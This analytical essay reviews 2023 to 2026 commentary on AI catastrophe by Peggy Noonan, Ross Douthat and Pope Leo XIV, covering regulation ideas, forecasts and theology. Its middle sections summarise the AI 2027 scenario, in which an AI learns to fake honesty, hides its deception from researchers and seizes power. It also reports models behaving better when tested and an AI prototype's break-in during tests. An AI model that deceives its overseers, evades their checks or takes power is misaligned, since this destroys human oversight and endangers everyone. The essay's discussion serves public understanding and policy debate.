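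Noonan called the speech "the biggest political self-own of our time." She thought Trump was ignorant of the subject and that it was shabby to imply that serious experts were cranks and left-wingers. She also thought he had made a terrible bet. If an AI disaster happened during his presidency, everyone would know he was responsible, because he had announced his decision to the whole world.

Noonan was right about the experts. Hinton now puts the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei has put the chance that the future goes "really, really badly" at 25%. Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune that the risk of extinction was not zero and that any more precise figure would be a guess. Hinton's and Amodei's figures are guesses too, and they measure different things, since the future can go very badly without human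 extinction. But these people are hard to dismiss as operatives of the left, as is Noonan, who wrote speeches for Reagan.

Noonan allowed that Trump might have been thinking of the economy, but replied that if the fears were right, the question was existential, not economic. They disagree about whether the fears are right. Trump evidently thinks the danger is too remote to justify giving up growth, and Noonan never said how likely a disaster would have to be before growth should come second. Altman did address this when he and Amodei briefed the Security Council that week. Bryant (2026), in *A.I. policy paralysis at a time of A.I. panic*, quotes him as saying that it did not matter whether people put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, 1% or 0.1%, because no such level was "remotely acceptable." Noonan complained that both men had seemed muted, which may be true of their manner but is a strange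 description of Altman's words.

### AI Theater

Noonan welcomed a Journal report that governments were planning an international framework for regulating AI, but she feared that the effort would become "AI Theater." She took the name from security theater, the airport searches that she thought served mainly to reassure passengers, since a sophisticated terrorist could always get through. In AI Theater, executives give warnings and officials respond with a commission or a framework, while the laboratories move faster than either can follow. She thought the executives benefited because they could look responsible by pleading for regulation, knowing that they would not get it.

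This criticism also applies to Noonan's own 2023 proposal, because a world congress debating AI for several years would be slower than almost any other commission. She avoided the problem then by asking for development to stop while the congress met. Without a halt, a commission has to keep up with the technology, and she had good reason to doubt that one could.

Noonan thought the heads of the companies could simply stop and agree on a safety regime. It exasperated her that people excused them as competitors who dislike each other. "This isn't seventh grade," she wrote. Dislike is a poor excuse, but competition is a more serious obstacle. A company that stops alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, and American antitrust law makes rivals wary of agreeing to hold back products. Congress could remove that legal risk, but Noonan addressed her complaint to the executives and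 did not ask Congress to do so.

She also described a video call that summer in which she told AI professionals, "You are going to cure cancer and blow up the world." She expected them to protest, but they smiled wryly and nodded. Their reaction proves little about the technology, but it makes it harder to believe that the industry's warnings are only a performance for the public, since the professionals had nothing to gain from agreeing with her.

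### Whether a guarantee of safety could work

In September, Noonan mainly proposed that companies be allowed to sell AI products only once they had "guaranteed they're safe." She had just described a CNN interview in which Hinton said governments should treat AI like drugs, which companies may not release until the Food and Drug Administration says they are safe. He also wanted companies to race to make AI "nicer" instead of smarter. Noonan's proposal resembles Hinton's, but it sets a stricter standard and is looser about who applies it.

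The Food and Drug Administration approves a drug if its reviewers decide that the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use, without requiring a guarantee of safety. It approves chemotherapy drugs that poison healthy cells, for example, because untreated cancer is usually worse. To get approval, a company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the agency for permission to try it on people. The company usually starts with a small group to find a tolerable dose, then tests whether the drug works in larger groups, often comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment.

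No AI company could honestly give the guarantee that Noonan asked for. Ibrahim, who works for one of the companies that would have to give it, would not say that the risk of extinction is zero. Taken literally, the rule would ban the sale of advanced AI until somebody found a way to prove it safe. Noonan might not object, because this would be a kind of pause with a stated condition for ending, which the pause she wanted in 2023 lacked. But she has distrusted the companies for years, and her rule would let them vouch for themselves, while Hinton's version puts an agency in charge.

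If Noonan meant a commercial guarantee, under which a company would have to pay for any damage its product did, the rule would be much easier to apply. Courts already treat defective goods this way. Such a guarantee would give companies a reason to guard against harms they could afford to pay for, but it would do little about a disaster that killed many people or bankrupted the company responsible.

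Hinton's comparison has problems of its own. A drug is the same substance in the trial and in the pharmacy, and its maker seeks approval for a stated use. People put a general AI model to many uses that no tester thought of, and they connect it to other software or run many copies together. A model may also behave better when it detects signs of testing. An AI regulator would therefore learn less from a model passing a fixed set of tests than the drug agency learns from a good clinical trial.

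A more serious problem for Noonan's proposal is that AI can do harm before anyone sells it. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that an internal research prototype carried out most of the July break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. A rule about sales would not have stopped it. Drug law deals with a similar problem by requiring permission before the first human trial, long before a drug goes on sale. The equivalent for AI would be requiring permission to train a powerful model or to let it act as an agent inside the company. Altman made a similar point to the Security Council when he spoke of models that "we should not train."

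A workable rule would look more like Hinton's than Noonan's. An agency would set the tests, weigh benefits against risks and have the power to refuse permission at each stage, including before a model's first use inside the company. This would also address Noonan's worry that commissions can't keep pace, because if companies need approval to proceed, a slow regulator delays them instead of leaving the public unprotected. The drawback is that useful products would arrive late. Critics of the drug agency have long argued that patients die waiting for medicines it will eventually approve, and a slow AI agency could hold up the cancer cures that Noonan hopes for.

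### The comparison with climate alarm

Others said before Trump that alarm about AI repeats alarm about the climate. Barton Swaim made the comparison in February in The Wall Street Journal, Noonan's paper, and the conservative commentator Ann Coulter made it mockingly in September. The title of The Patriot Post's *AI and the Same Old Politicized Hysteria* (2026), published the week of Trump's speech, also suggests that the alarm about AI is nothing new.

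Noonan knew people who were also calm about AI. One told her that others had alarmed him too often, over the Y2K computer bug, global warming and nuclear proliferation, "and yet here we are." She attributed his calm to optimism, a touching belief that sensible people are in charge, and the ordinary human expectation that things will go on as before. As an example, she told a story from *Regime Change*, a history of Trump's second administration by Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan. Before the war with Iran, Trump told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, who had warned him against it, that things would be all right. When Carlson asked how he knew, Trump said, "Because it always is."

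It is a good story, and it shows that "it always is" can be a bad rule for a president. But Noonan's explanation of why people are calm doesn't show that they are wrong to be calm. Her opponents could just as easily attribute her alarm to her temperament or her religion.

A better answer to Trump's comparison is that climate scientists never made the forecast he cited as a failure, and the planet has warmed much as they said it would. The 12 years go back to a 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body, which found that the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by almost half by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius. Some politicians turned this into a claim that the world would end in 12 years. The report did not predict that everyone would be dead by 2030, and 2030 is still more than three years away.

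The other examples aren't reassuring either. Y2K caused little trouble partly because programmers had spent years repairing old software. Nuclear weapons spread more slowly than people feared while governments worked hard to stop the spread. A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster will later look like a false alarm to anyone who forgets what they did. People who believe in a danger can abuse this argument by taking credit for every disaster that doesn't happen. To claim credit fairly with AI, they would need evidence that somebody had taken precautions and that the precautions had worked.

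Oil companies spent years casting doubt on climate science, whereas the heads of the leading AI laboratories have said publicly that their own products might lead to catastrophe. Their warnings are not free of self-interest, since talk of danger can make a product seem powerful, but they undercut Trump's suggestion that the left invented AI alarm to restrain business.

His comparison has more force against predictions with dates. Campaigners who announced imminent deadlines for the planet hurt their cause, and people worried about AI can make the same mistake. In *AI #194*, the blogger thezvi advised readers in November to prepare both for a very strange 2027 and for life still being mostly normal in 2029. He warned that critics would treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that the worriers had been wrong. Someone who gives a danger a 20% chance, however, expects it not to happen four times out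 of five. He granted that the worriers should lose some credibility, but only about as much as the forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Trump a real chance when others thought Clinton was 99% certain to win.

This defense covers people who state their odds and revise them, but Noonan gives no odds. She writes that something terrible "likely will go wrong" during Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029, so readers will be able to check her prediction then.

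### What AI was invented to do

Noonan's October 15 column, *History Raises Its Eyebrows at the Week in AI*, carried a subheading about a Google executive's warning that serious incidents would begin in 2027, then 11 weeks away. But she opened the column by asking what people had invented AI to do. She accepted that it can find cures and may cause great loss of life.

Noonan drew part of her answer from a mild summer morning in Kansas, when her host turned the car's air conditioning up until it was freezing. She asked why Americans do this, and he said, "Because we can." Noonan thought AI had come about in much the same way, and that its makers had thought up the benefits afterward. In her view, they wanted power and wealth, and were drawn to the "technological sweetness" of a hard problem with an elegant solution. When AI began to attract wide attention about four years earlier, she wrote,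 nobody had declared an objective like splitting the atom to win the war.

That last claim is too strong. OpenAI had said for years that its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most work, benefits all of humanity. Noonan could reply that this mission specifies who should benefit from AI, not what AI is for. But the inventors of electricity and the computer didn't foresee every use either, and few people think worse of those technologies for it.

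A technology can have a clear purpose and still be unsafe. The atomic bomb's purpose was about as clear as any invention's. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built it, later said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it works. Noonan's phrase closely resembles his, and if he was right, her worry about sweetness applies even to projects with a declared goal. AI's lack of a single purpose does affect regulation. The drug agency can weigh a medicine's risks against its benefit for one disease, but an AI regulator would have no single benefit to weigh against the risks.

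Noonan's account of AI makers' motives had changed little since 2023. RealClearMarkets' *Contra Peggy Noonan, There Are No Business "Gods"* (2023) replied that she need not fear Silicon Valley's titans because success there rarely lasts. It noted that Apple was close to bankruptcy less than 17 years after its initial public offering, the biggest since Ford's. But markets usually take years to humble a company, and AI could do great harm in the meantime.

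Her example of such harm was an attack by AI agents on Chicago's electric grid. Six days later, the Axios article *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) described research suggesting that operators of these systems were running out of time to prepare. This makes the Chicago attack more plausible than it would have been in 2023, but AI that is better at hacking power systems is still some way from agents that decide to black out a city for months.

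### November: outages, data centers and a new remedy

Just before the midterm elections, in a column mostly about Trump, Noonan wrote that AI was adding "another dollop of existential dread" to voters' worries about issues such as inflation and corruption. Polls suggest she was right about voters' mood. In July, Conti (2026) wrote in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* that Americans' attitudes to AI mostly ranged "from ambivalence to horror." But Noonan gave AI a single sentence and said the election was all about Trump, so by her account AI was a secondary issue.

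She returned to the subject after the vote, in a column that the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily summarized on November 20 in *WSJ知名專欄作家努南警告AI危機迫近 2027年恐成失控轉捩點* (2026). In 40 of 41 local referendums, voters had supported limits on building data centers. Noonan believed that they objected to the noise, the demand for power and water, and the small number of permanent jobs, but also that they feared AI would escape control, did not trust billionaires to put ordinary people first, and hoped to slow the technology down. She contrasted them with wealthier Americans, whose retirement savings depended heavily on AI companies. Anthropic had admitted in its prospectus that its AI might pose a catastrophic or existential risk to humanity, but people still rushed to buy the shares. The company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading, according to The New Republic's *Is the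 Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?*.

The votes are evidence of opposition to data centers but not of the reason for it, since someone worried about electricity bills and someone worried about superintelligence would vote the same way. The prospectus is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies selling shares list every risk their lawyers can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

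Noonan's weakest argument concerned a series of outages that had struck Microsoft, air traffic control, banks and the National Security Agency the week before. She reported the government's statement that it had found no sign of a coordinated attack, but suggested that the failures might be the start of an AI crisis and that trouble an insider had predicted for 2027 was arriving early. Investigators found ordinary causes. IBTimes UK reports that the Federal Aviation Administration's problem came from the installation of a router, JPMorgan Chase's from a software bug and Microsoft's from a shortage of network capacity. Her suggestion is a strong example for critics who compare AI alarm to climate alarm. The outages are not evidence of an attack by AI agents, though they do show how much depends on a few fragile systems, which would matter if AI agents ever attacked them.

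An executive at a large AI company told Noonan to expect two or three years of considerable disorder, after which AI would have learned enough from each attack to make defense stronger than offense. She replied that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl might happen in the meantime and kill people. Even if the executive is right about the long run, he described a dangerous period without explaining how to get through it.

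Noonan's remedies were now more specific than a pause and a congress. She endorsed measures that people in the industry and safety experts had proposed: a pause in research on recursive self-improvement, limits on computing power and a halt to some other research until safeguards improve. Laws and audits would enforce them. These measures are narrower than her 2023 demand, which covered AI development in general, and would leave most uses of AI alone. Unlike the sales rule she suggested in September, they would also apply to systems still in the laboratory.

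The limits on computing power would be the easiest to enforce, because inspectors can count chips and measure a data center's electricity use. A pause on self-improvement would be much harder to define. According to Amodei, AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code in January, and some of that code presumably helps build its next models. A law would have to specify how much of this work AI may do before people are no longer directing it, and auditors would need to see inside the companies to check.

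## Ross Douthat on AI forecasts and the people who make them

Ross Douthat has examined the experts' warnings more closely than Noonan, who largely accepted them and argued about whom to blame and what to do. He asks how anybody could know that a disaster is coming, and he interviews people who make such forecasts. Between 2023 and 2026 he came to take the forecasts more seriously, but he has been reluctant to give odds or recommend a law.

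### The sparrows and the owl

In *Fear of an A.I. Pundit*, Douthat retold a fable from *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. The column dates from the spring of 2023, since Douthat mentions that Musk and others had "just signed" the open letter calling for a six-month pause.

In the fable, a flock of sparrows tires of its hard life and decides that an owl could help build nests, look after the young and watch for predators. The sparrows plan to find an egg or an owlet to raise. One of them, Scronkfinkle, suggests working out how to tame an owl first. The others reply that finding one will be hard enough, and they leave to search. Scronkfinkle and a few companions stay behind to study taming without an owl to practice on, afraid that the others will come back with one at any moment.

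Douthat thought people who worry about AI saw chatbots as the owlet and themselves as Scronkfinkle. But he thought they had a harder job than Scronkfinkle, because sparrows know what an owl is and can picture its claws and beak, while nobody has seen a superintelligence. People who fear one can offer only uncertain scenarios based on guesses about what a greater mind could do. Douthat granted that this did not make them wrong, and that not knowing might even be a reason to be more afraid. But he doubted they could win political support, because people usually restrain a technology after they have seen the harm it does. The nuclear test ban treaties came after Hiroshima, he wrote, and it is hard to imagine persuading anyone in 1993 to regulate TikTok.

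People sometimes restrict a technology before it does harm. Many countries banned human cloning before anyone had cloned a human, and the geneticists who met at Asilomar limited their experiments without waiting for an accident. But people could easily picture a cloned child or an escaped germ. These cases suggest that people can act against a harm they haven't suffered, as long as they can imagine it clearly.

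Douthat admitted that he struggled to imagine the harm from AI, or even to say what "superintelligence" meant. So he asked a narrower question, whether a very powerful AI would predict the future much better than people do. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has found that some people, whom he calls superforecasters, predict events better than pundits. Early in the Syrian civil war, the average pundit might have given President Bashar al-Assad a 40% chance of losing power within six months, while the superforecasters put it below 25%. That improvement is not enough for a statesman to rely on. A far better forecaster could name the plotters and the month of the coup. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had imagined a malevolent AI that rises to power by giving the North Korean dictator Kim Jong-un advice that always works. Douthat assumed that no intelligence could do this,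 because the world is too complex to predict in such detail and each gain in intelligence would help less than the last.

Douthat may well be right about the limits of prediction. Weather forecasters face a similar problem, since tiny measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless, however good the computer. But this would rule out only one way for AI to be dangerous. An AI system doesn't need to foresee the future to break into a computer network or help somebody design a pathogen, and in a contest with people it would only have to predict a little better than they do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't need to foresee the future either. Their attack also gave the public a first, small example of the danger, which makes it easier to imagine than it was when Douthat wrote.

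### The AI 2027 scenario

Two years after that column, Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Alexander's collaborators, who had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI may escape human control within a few years. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) had Kokotajlo explain the story step by step.

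The story starts with programming. Companies are training AI agents to complete tasks on their own, as remote employees do. By early 2027 the agents can replace software engineers, which speeds up AI research because so much of it is writing code. AI then takes over the rest of the research, speeding it up again. Within a year, the leading company goes from systems much like those of 2025 to superintelligence.

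In the scenario, people lose control of the AI during the same months. Kokotajlo explained that developers train these systems without understanding how they work, and cannot easily tell an AI that shares their goals from one that only pretends to. The company in the scenario grades its AI on how impressive its research is and adds some training in honesty, but it can penalize only the lies it catches. The AI therefore learns to pursue success in research and to appear honest. Kokotajlo compared it to a call center worker who seems to want only to solve your problem but also cares about whatever his pay depends on.

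In the scenario, researchers at the company find signs in the third quarter of 2027 that the AI is deceiving them, and the company has to choose between an easy fix and a thorough one. If the company chooses the easy fix, the AI only learns to hide its deception better. Fear of China pushes the American government to give the AI more and more control over the economy and the military, and all seems to go well until the AI has enough power to stop pretending. It kills everyone by mid-2030, which makes room for more solar panels and data centers, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. If the company chooses the thorough fix, people survive in great wealth and hardly anyone has a job.

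Even this better ending leaves a few people with enormous power. Kokotajlo expected one to three "armies" of superintelligences, each of which would obey the chief executive of the company that built it unless the government stepped in. Douthat thought this was basically incompatible with representative democracy. Kokotajlo replied that it didn't have to be, because the United States has a powerful army without being ruled by its generals. Other institutions limit what the generals can do with the army, and Congress could likewise be allowed to see what the AI was doing and have a say in its goals.

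### Douthat's objections

Douthat said he doubted the forecast's speed more than its outcome. He had just watched a video of advanced robots struggling to open a refrigerator, and writing about zoning had taught him how slowly things get built. He argued that even a superintelligence would need land and supply chains, which people control. He guessed that it would take five to ten years to get from the best design for a robot plumber to large numbers of factories producing it. Kokotajlo expected it to happen much faster. He thought governments would set up special zones without red tape for fear of falling behind China. American car factories had switched to making bombers within a couple of years during World War II, and he thought a superintelligence might manage a similar conversion in six months.

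Douthat also doubted that people would want the machines. He thought a robot plumber might never be much better than a human one. He also planned to keep hiring a human research assistant, even though the best AI models might already be better in some ways.

Kokotajlo's strongest reply was that a slower timetable would not help much. If the robot economy takes five years to build instead of one, and the AI deceives the government the whole time, people have five years to turn things around but see no reason to. This is a serious answer, but it understates the value of delay. In Kokotajlo's own story, the AI has to wait until it no longer needs people. If people are checking on the AI, each year of delay from permits and shortages is another year in which they might catch it lying while they can still do something about it.

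Douthat hoped that hallucination, the tendency of AI models to make things up, might also limit what the models could do. The Times had recently reported that some new models were better at math but hallucinated more. Kokotajlo agreed that most hallucinations were just mistakes and that progress would not be smooth. He worried more about the smaller number of cases where a model seemed to know something was false and said it anyway. But he was glad these lies had appeared early, while they did little damage, because that gave researchers a couple of years to look for a lasting fix.

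Douthat then returned to the point he had made with Hiroshima. He said politicians don't regulate against dangers that exist only in papers, so anyone who wanted limits on AI might have to hope for an AI mistake that killed people. Kokotajlo agreed that people learn best from harsh experience, but he thought that with this danger the experience would come too late. He also did not expect a chatbot's lies to move a government. The break-ins of 2026 were more alarming than a lying chatbot but killed no one. Afterward some companies slowed their own work, but Trump still refused to rein AI in, which roughly fits Douthat's view of politics.

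Douthat and Kokotajlo also discussed consciousness. Douthat thought an AI that could stand outside its own thinking would be more likely to form a view of its destiny and wipe people out. Kokotajlo answered that if consciousness means the ability to reflect on how you might be wrong, companies will train AI to have it, because difficult work requires it. He left open whether AI would have real experiences. The scenario doesn't depend on that, because an AI could plan and conceal its plans whether or not it felt anything.

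### Three reasons to listen

The day after the interview appeared, Douthat (2025), in *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?*, told readers that they should take the forecast seriously, though he was not moving his family to a bunker in Alaska. He wrote that AI had kept improving faster than many observers expected, and that bold predictions had tended to be better guides than cautious ones. He argued that slower progress would still bring milder versions of the same problems, with people feeling obsolete and a great disaster possible if the systems got out of control. He added that many of the people running the AI industry believed in these visions of the future, rightly or not.

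The claim about bold predictions is easy to overrate. Douthat was thinking partly of a forecast that Kokotajlo made in 2021. According to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, it anticipated the rapid spread of chatbots and the importance of inference-time scaling, or giving a model more computing power while it works on an answer. That forecast is impressive, but many people make bold forecasts, and journalists seek out those who turned out to be right, some of whom were lucky.

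The beliefs of the industry's leaders are a reason to find out what they intend, which helps explain why Douthat interviews them. Those beliefs aren't evidence that the forecast is true, and he didn't present them as such. His claim about milder versions is the most durable of the three because it doesn't depend on a date. Even if superintelligence takes until 2040, AI could cause a terrible accident before then.

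### Where the forecast stands now

AI 2027 described faster progress than its authors expected. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median date for the "intelligence explosion," which he thought was as likely to come before that date as after it, had already slipped to 2028. Other team members, including Alexander, had medians ranging from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

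By the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project had pushed its forecast back further. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted that AI would fully automate coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), drawing on The Guardian, reported a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. It also quoted Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, as saying that people were beginning to recognize the enormous inertia of the real world. This resembles Douthat's objection about factories and zoning. But the group changed its date largely because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated.

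Kokotajlo then moved his median forecast for the automation of coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He defined this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August. On November 10 the group published another update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All."

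This last change followed METR's report on how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, and other forecasters reacted to it too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Thezvi himself is more cautious, putting the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility.

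A forecast that moves several years later and then most of the way back within about a year is a poor basis for planning around any particular date. This supports Douthat's reluctance to bet on Kokotajlo's timetable, but it isn't a reason to dismiss Kokotajlo, since forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes. The first steps in the causal chain have held up better than the dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander credits AI 2027 with predicting that coding agents would rise and quickly take over in early 2026. He is grading his own team's work, but AI had taken over much of the coding at Anthropic by then. The end of the chain, in which AI hides its aims until it can seize power, remains untested. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction, which is still true of that part, as it would be of almost any scenario about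 the future.

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, turned from prediction to advice with *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group imagines that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments acted decisively, and it describes how they could delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* reports that the group wants a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and let outsiders see everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. Even with the slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

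Semafor reported that accelerationists dismissed the plan's premise that superintelligence threatens humanity. Faster, Please!'s *Superintelligence soon* objects more generally that if a key premise of such a scenario is plainly absurd, readers may reasonably treat the whole scenario the same way. That is fair when everything else depends on the premise, but the case for outside inspection, for example, doesn't depend on the economy doubling every year.

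### Europe in 1500

By early 2026 Douthat was describing his uncertainty with a new comparison. *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe* (Douthat, 2026) compares the present to the years just after Columbus, when Europeans knew that something lay across the Atlantic but not what it was. They depended on reports from adventurers, who had good reason to exaggerate because they needed money for the next voyage. Douthat, who can't code and lives far from Silicon Valley, felt he was in the same position with AI.

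Douthat held open three possibilities. AI might matter about as much as the internet, as if Columbus had found some interesting and profitable islands. It might matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, as if continents lay beyond the islands and empires would rise and fall over them. Or it might end ordinary human history, with people merging with their machines or dying because of them, which he compared to Ponce de León's search for the Fountain of Youth. Explorers of the Americas did find continents, but Douthat warned that this didn't mean AI would prove as important as the Industrial Revolution.

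Douthat suggested that readers who thought AI was all hype look at Moltbook, a site where AI agents invent religions and discuss hiding things from humans. This is some of his weakest evidence, because the agents learned from human writing, as did the Bing chatbot that wrote about its shadow self, and people can tell the agents what to post.

The analogy is more useful for showing that people make lasting decisions about a discovery before they understand it. Douthat wrote that decisions made soon after Columbus's discovery had lasting effects, some good and some morally disastrous. He gave no examples, but there are many. In 1494 Spain and Portugal divided the lands across the Atlantic along a line through places that neither had explored. Part of Brazil turned out to be on Portugal's side, which is why Brazilians speak Portuguese. On Hispaniola, Spanish settlers forced the native people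 to work for them, and most of the island's native people had died by 1542, when the Spanish Crown passed its New Laws to protect native people.

Europeans could not have understood the Americas without going there, and companies that release AI gradually defend themselves with much the same argument. But Europeans could have explored a coast without claiming it or enslaving its inhabitants, and AI developers can study a model under tight security without giving it access to the internet.

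The comparison also makes Douthat's middle possibility sound too safe. He wrote that the Age of Discovery transformed the world without changing the fundamentals of human existence. It looks that way from Europe, but the peoples of the Caribbean and Mexico suffered mass death and lost their independence. If superintelligent AI is the more powerful newcomer, humanity might be in their position instead of Spain's. A change on the scale of the Age of Discovery could therefore be catastrophic even if history went on afterward.

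Douthat's analogy between AI and the exploration of the Americas makes AI seem like something to discover, when people can still choose not to build some of it. The Americas existed before the explorers arrived, and no decision in Madrid could change what they would find, whereas developers decide which AI systems will exist.

### "Are you on my side?"

Later that February, Douthat interviewed Amodei and asked him, "Are you on my side?" Kokotajlo had told Douthat the year before that AI leaders definitely expected something to supersede the human race, and that many imagined people sipping margaritas while superintelligences ran everything. Douthat suspected that some went further and considered it "speciesist" to care much about human survival if AI could go on to colonize the galaxy. Kokotajlo confirmed that some people thought so, and Douthat wanted to know whether Amodei was one of them.

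Amodei's public statements suggest that he does not favor handing control to AI, since he has rejected the idea of people giving up their free will to it. But thezvi writes in *AI #197* that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." He argues that strong forces will push people to hand control to a superintelligence once one exists, even if they now say they are against it.

Good intentions would not have prevented the disaster in AI 2027, because the executives in that story never set out to kill anyone. An executive who answers yes to Douthat's question has therefore addressed only part of the danger. It would be more useful to know how he would find out if his AI was not on his side. His yes is also hard to verify. When Kokotajlo warned against taking AI leaders' words at face value, Douthat joked that this was much like a superintelligent AI. An executive in an interview does resemble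 a model that detects it is being tested, since both have an incentive to give the answer the questioner wants.

Douthat thinks existential risk from AI is real enough that people should "absolutely be open to" it, but he gives no probability. He expects the physical world and human stubbornness to slow AI down, and his guess of five to ten years is for robot factories, not catastrophe. In 2023 he described the proposed six-month pause without saying whether he supported it. He ended the New World column by saying that he could not tell readers what decisions to make about AI, and urged them only to shift some of their attention to it from Trump, Iran and the Epstein files. He was joking when he told Kokotajlo that he would see him on the front lines of the Butlerian Jihad, the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

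A senator could turn some of Noonan's proposals into a bill, despite their flaws, but couldn't do that with Douthat's request to pay attention. It would be partly unfair to fault him for this. A columnist who can't judge the technical claims is right to say so, and his interviews get powerful people to explain themselves in public. He has questioned Peter Thiel and J.D. Vance, who read AI 2027. If politicians act only after a disaster, as Douthat believes, it will also matter whether the public has already thought about what to do.

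But Douthat's uncertainty doesn't justify only paying attention. If nobody knows whether AI is a chain of islands or something that ends human history, it makes sense to prefer measures that would help in either case and to avoid irreversible decisions. Independent inspection of the leading companies would be useful even if AI turned out to matter no more than the internet, and it would cost far less than a pause. Douthat could recommend it without choosing among his three possibilities. Kokotajlo is no surer than Douthat that anyone in power will listen, but he told Axios that it was still good to recommend "what would actually be good."

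## Ross Douthat, Pope Leo XIV and the theological argument

When Douthat asked Amodei whether he was on humanity's side, Douthat assumed that humanity deserves support, which some in the AI industry apparently doubt. Christians have long had a reason to believe it does, because they hold that God made every human being in his own image. Pope Leo XIV relied on this belief in a 2026 letter on AI. Douthat has written about the letter, the survival of human cultures and the puzzle of consciousness.

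The writers in this debate use words like "extinction" and "apocalypse" both for cultural loss, in which languages, faiths or ways of life disappear while people live on, and for literal human extinction. A measure that prevents one may do nothing to prevent the other.

### The encyclical

Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, a formal papal teaching letter titled *Magnifica humanitas*, on May 15, 2026, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the notice that accompanied its release ten days later. He chose the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, the encyclical in which Leo XIII condemned socialism and called for humane working conditions during the Industrial Revolution. Two days after his election, Leo XIV had said he wanted to guide the Church through AI as his namesake had guided it through industrialization.

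Palladium, a magazine of politics and ideas, reported that Leo presented the encyclical himself, a task popes usually leave to a cardinal. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, sat beside him. The company had asked the Church for advice on the "constitution" that sets out moral principles for its models, and Olah said it needed "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend."

AI takes up less of the letter than the publicity suggested. The National Catholic Reporter found that almost half of the letter traces the Church's social teaching from *Rerum novarum* to Pope Francis. A Vatican source told the paper that AI was "in a way" the central case study but that the letter was not an AI encyclical. The Catholic philosopher Edward Feser complained in *Leo XIV contra new Babel* (2026) that people on social media seemed to think the letter was mainly about AI, with remarks on slavery and just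 war tacked on.

Richards (2026), in *Pope Leo’s Message in ‘Magnifica Humanitas’*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, calls the letter "perfectly timed" and quotes Leo as denying that technology is "inherently evil." But Leo also denies that it is neutral, because it acquires "the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate, and use it." This is close to Noonan's claim in 2023 that AI would be as good or bad as its creators, though Leo extends the responsibility to investors, officials and ordinary users. Like Noonan's claim, his does not account for loss of control.

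The comparison with 1891 also makes it natural to accept AI and argue about the terms. Leo XIII asked what factory owners owed their workers and did not call for the factories to close. By then industrialization had been under way for more than a century and its abuses were obvious, whereas Leo XIV was writing less than four years after the release of ChatGPT. Palladium calls the analogy "something of a stretch" for a different reason: Leo XIII wrote *Rerum novarum* with plain authority, while Leo XIV seems just as concerned with justifying the Church's right to discuss AI at all. The analogy is weakest for existential risk, because nobody could write a better law after such a catastrophe, as legislators did after mine collapses and factory fires.

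### The image of God

According to the doctrine of the image of God, people have dignity because of their relation to God rather than their abilities, so a newborn baby has as much of it as a physicist. On this view, greater intelligence doesn't make someone worth more, and a machine that outperformed everyone at everything would still have no claim to take humanity's place.

Leo's version draws on personalism, a school of thought that Palladium traces to the theologian Jacques Maritain in the 1930s. Maritain thought that human beings have a material pole, which includes our bodies, quirks and social roles, and a spiritual pole, which he called the true person. The spiritual pole is where we know and love, and where we resemble God. The phrase "human person" appears 39 times in the encyclical, and Leo uses the idea to explain what AI lacks. AI systems can imitate language and simulate empathy,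 he writes, but "they do not understand what they produce." They also have no conscience. On this view, a model that could recite everything ever written about ethics and always behaved well would still not be a moral being, because it can't love.

The argument works best against people who would welcome a successor to humanity. If worth depended on intelligence, a superintelligence would be worth more than we are, and its builders could call our replacement progress. But almost nobody thinks that a brilliant person may dispose of a dull one. A reader who doesn't believe in God can agree that all human beings have equal worth, but needs another basis for it.

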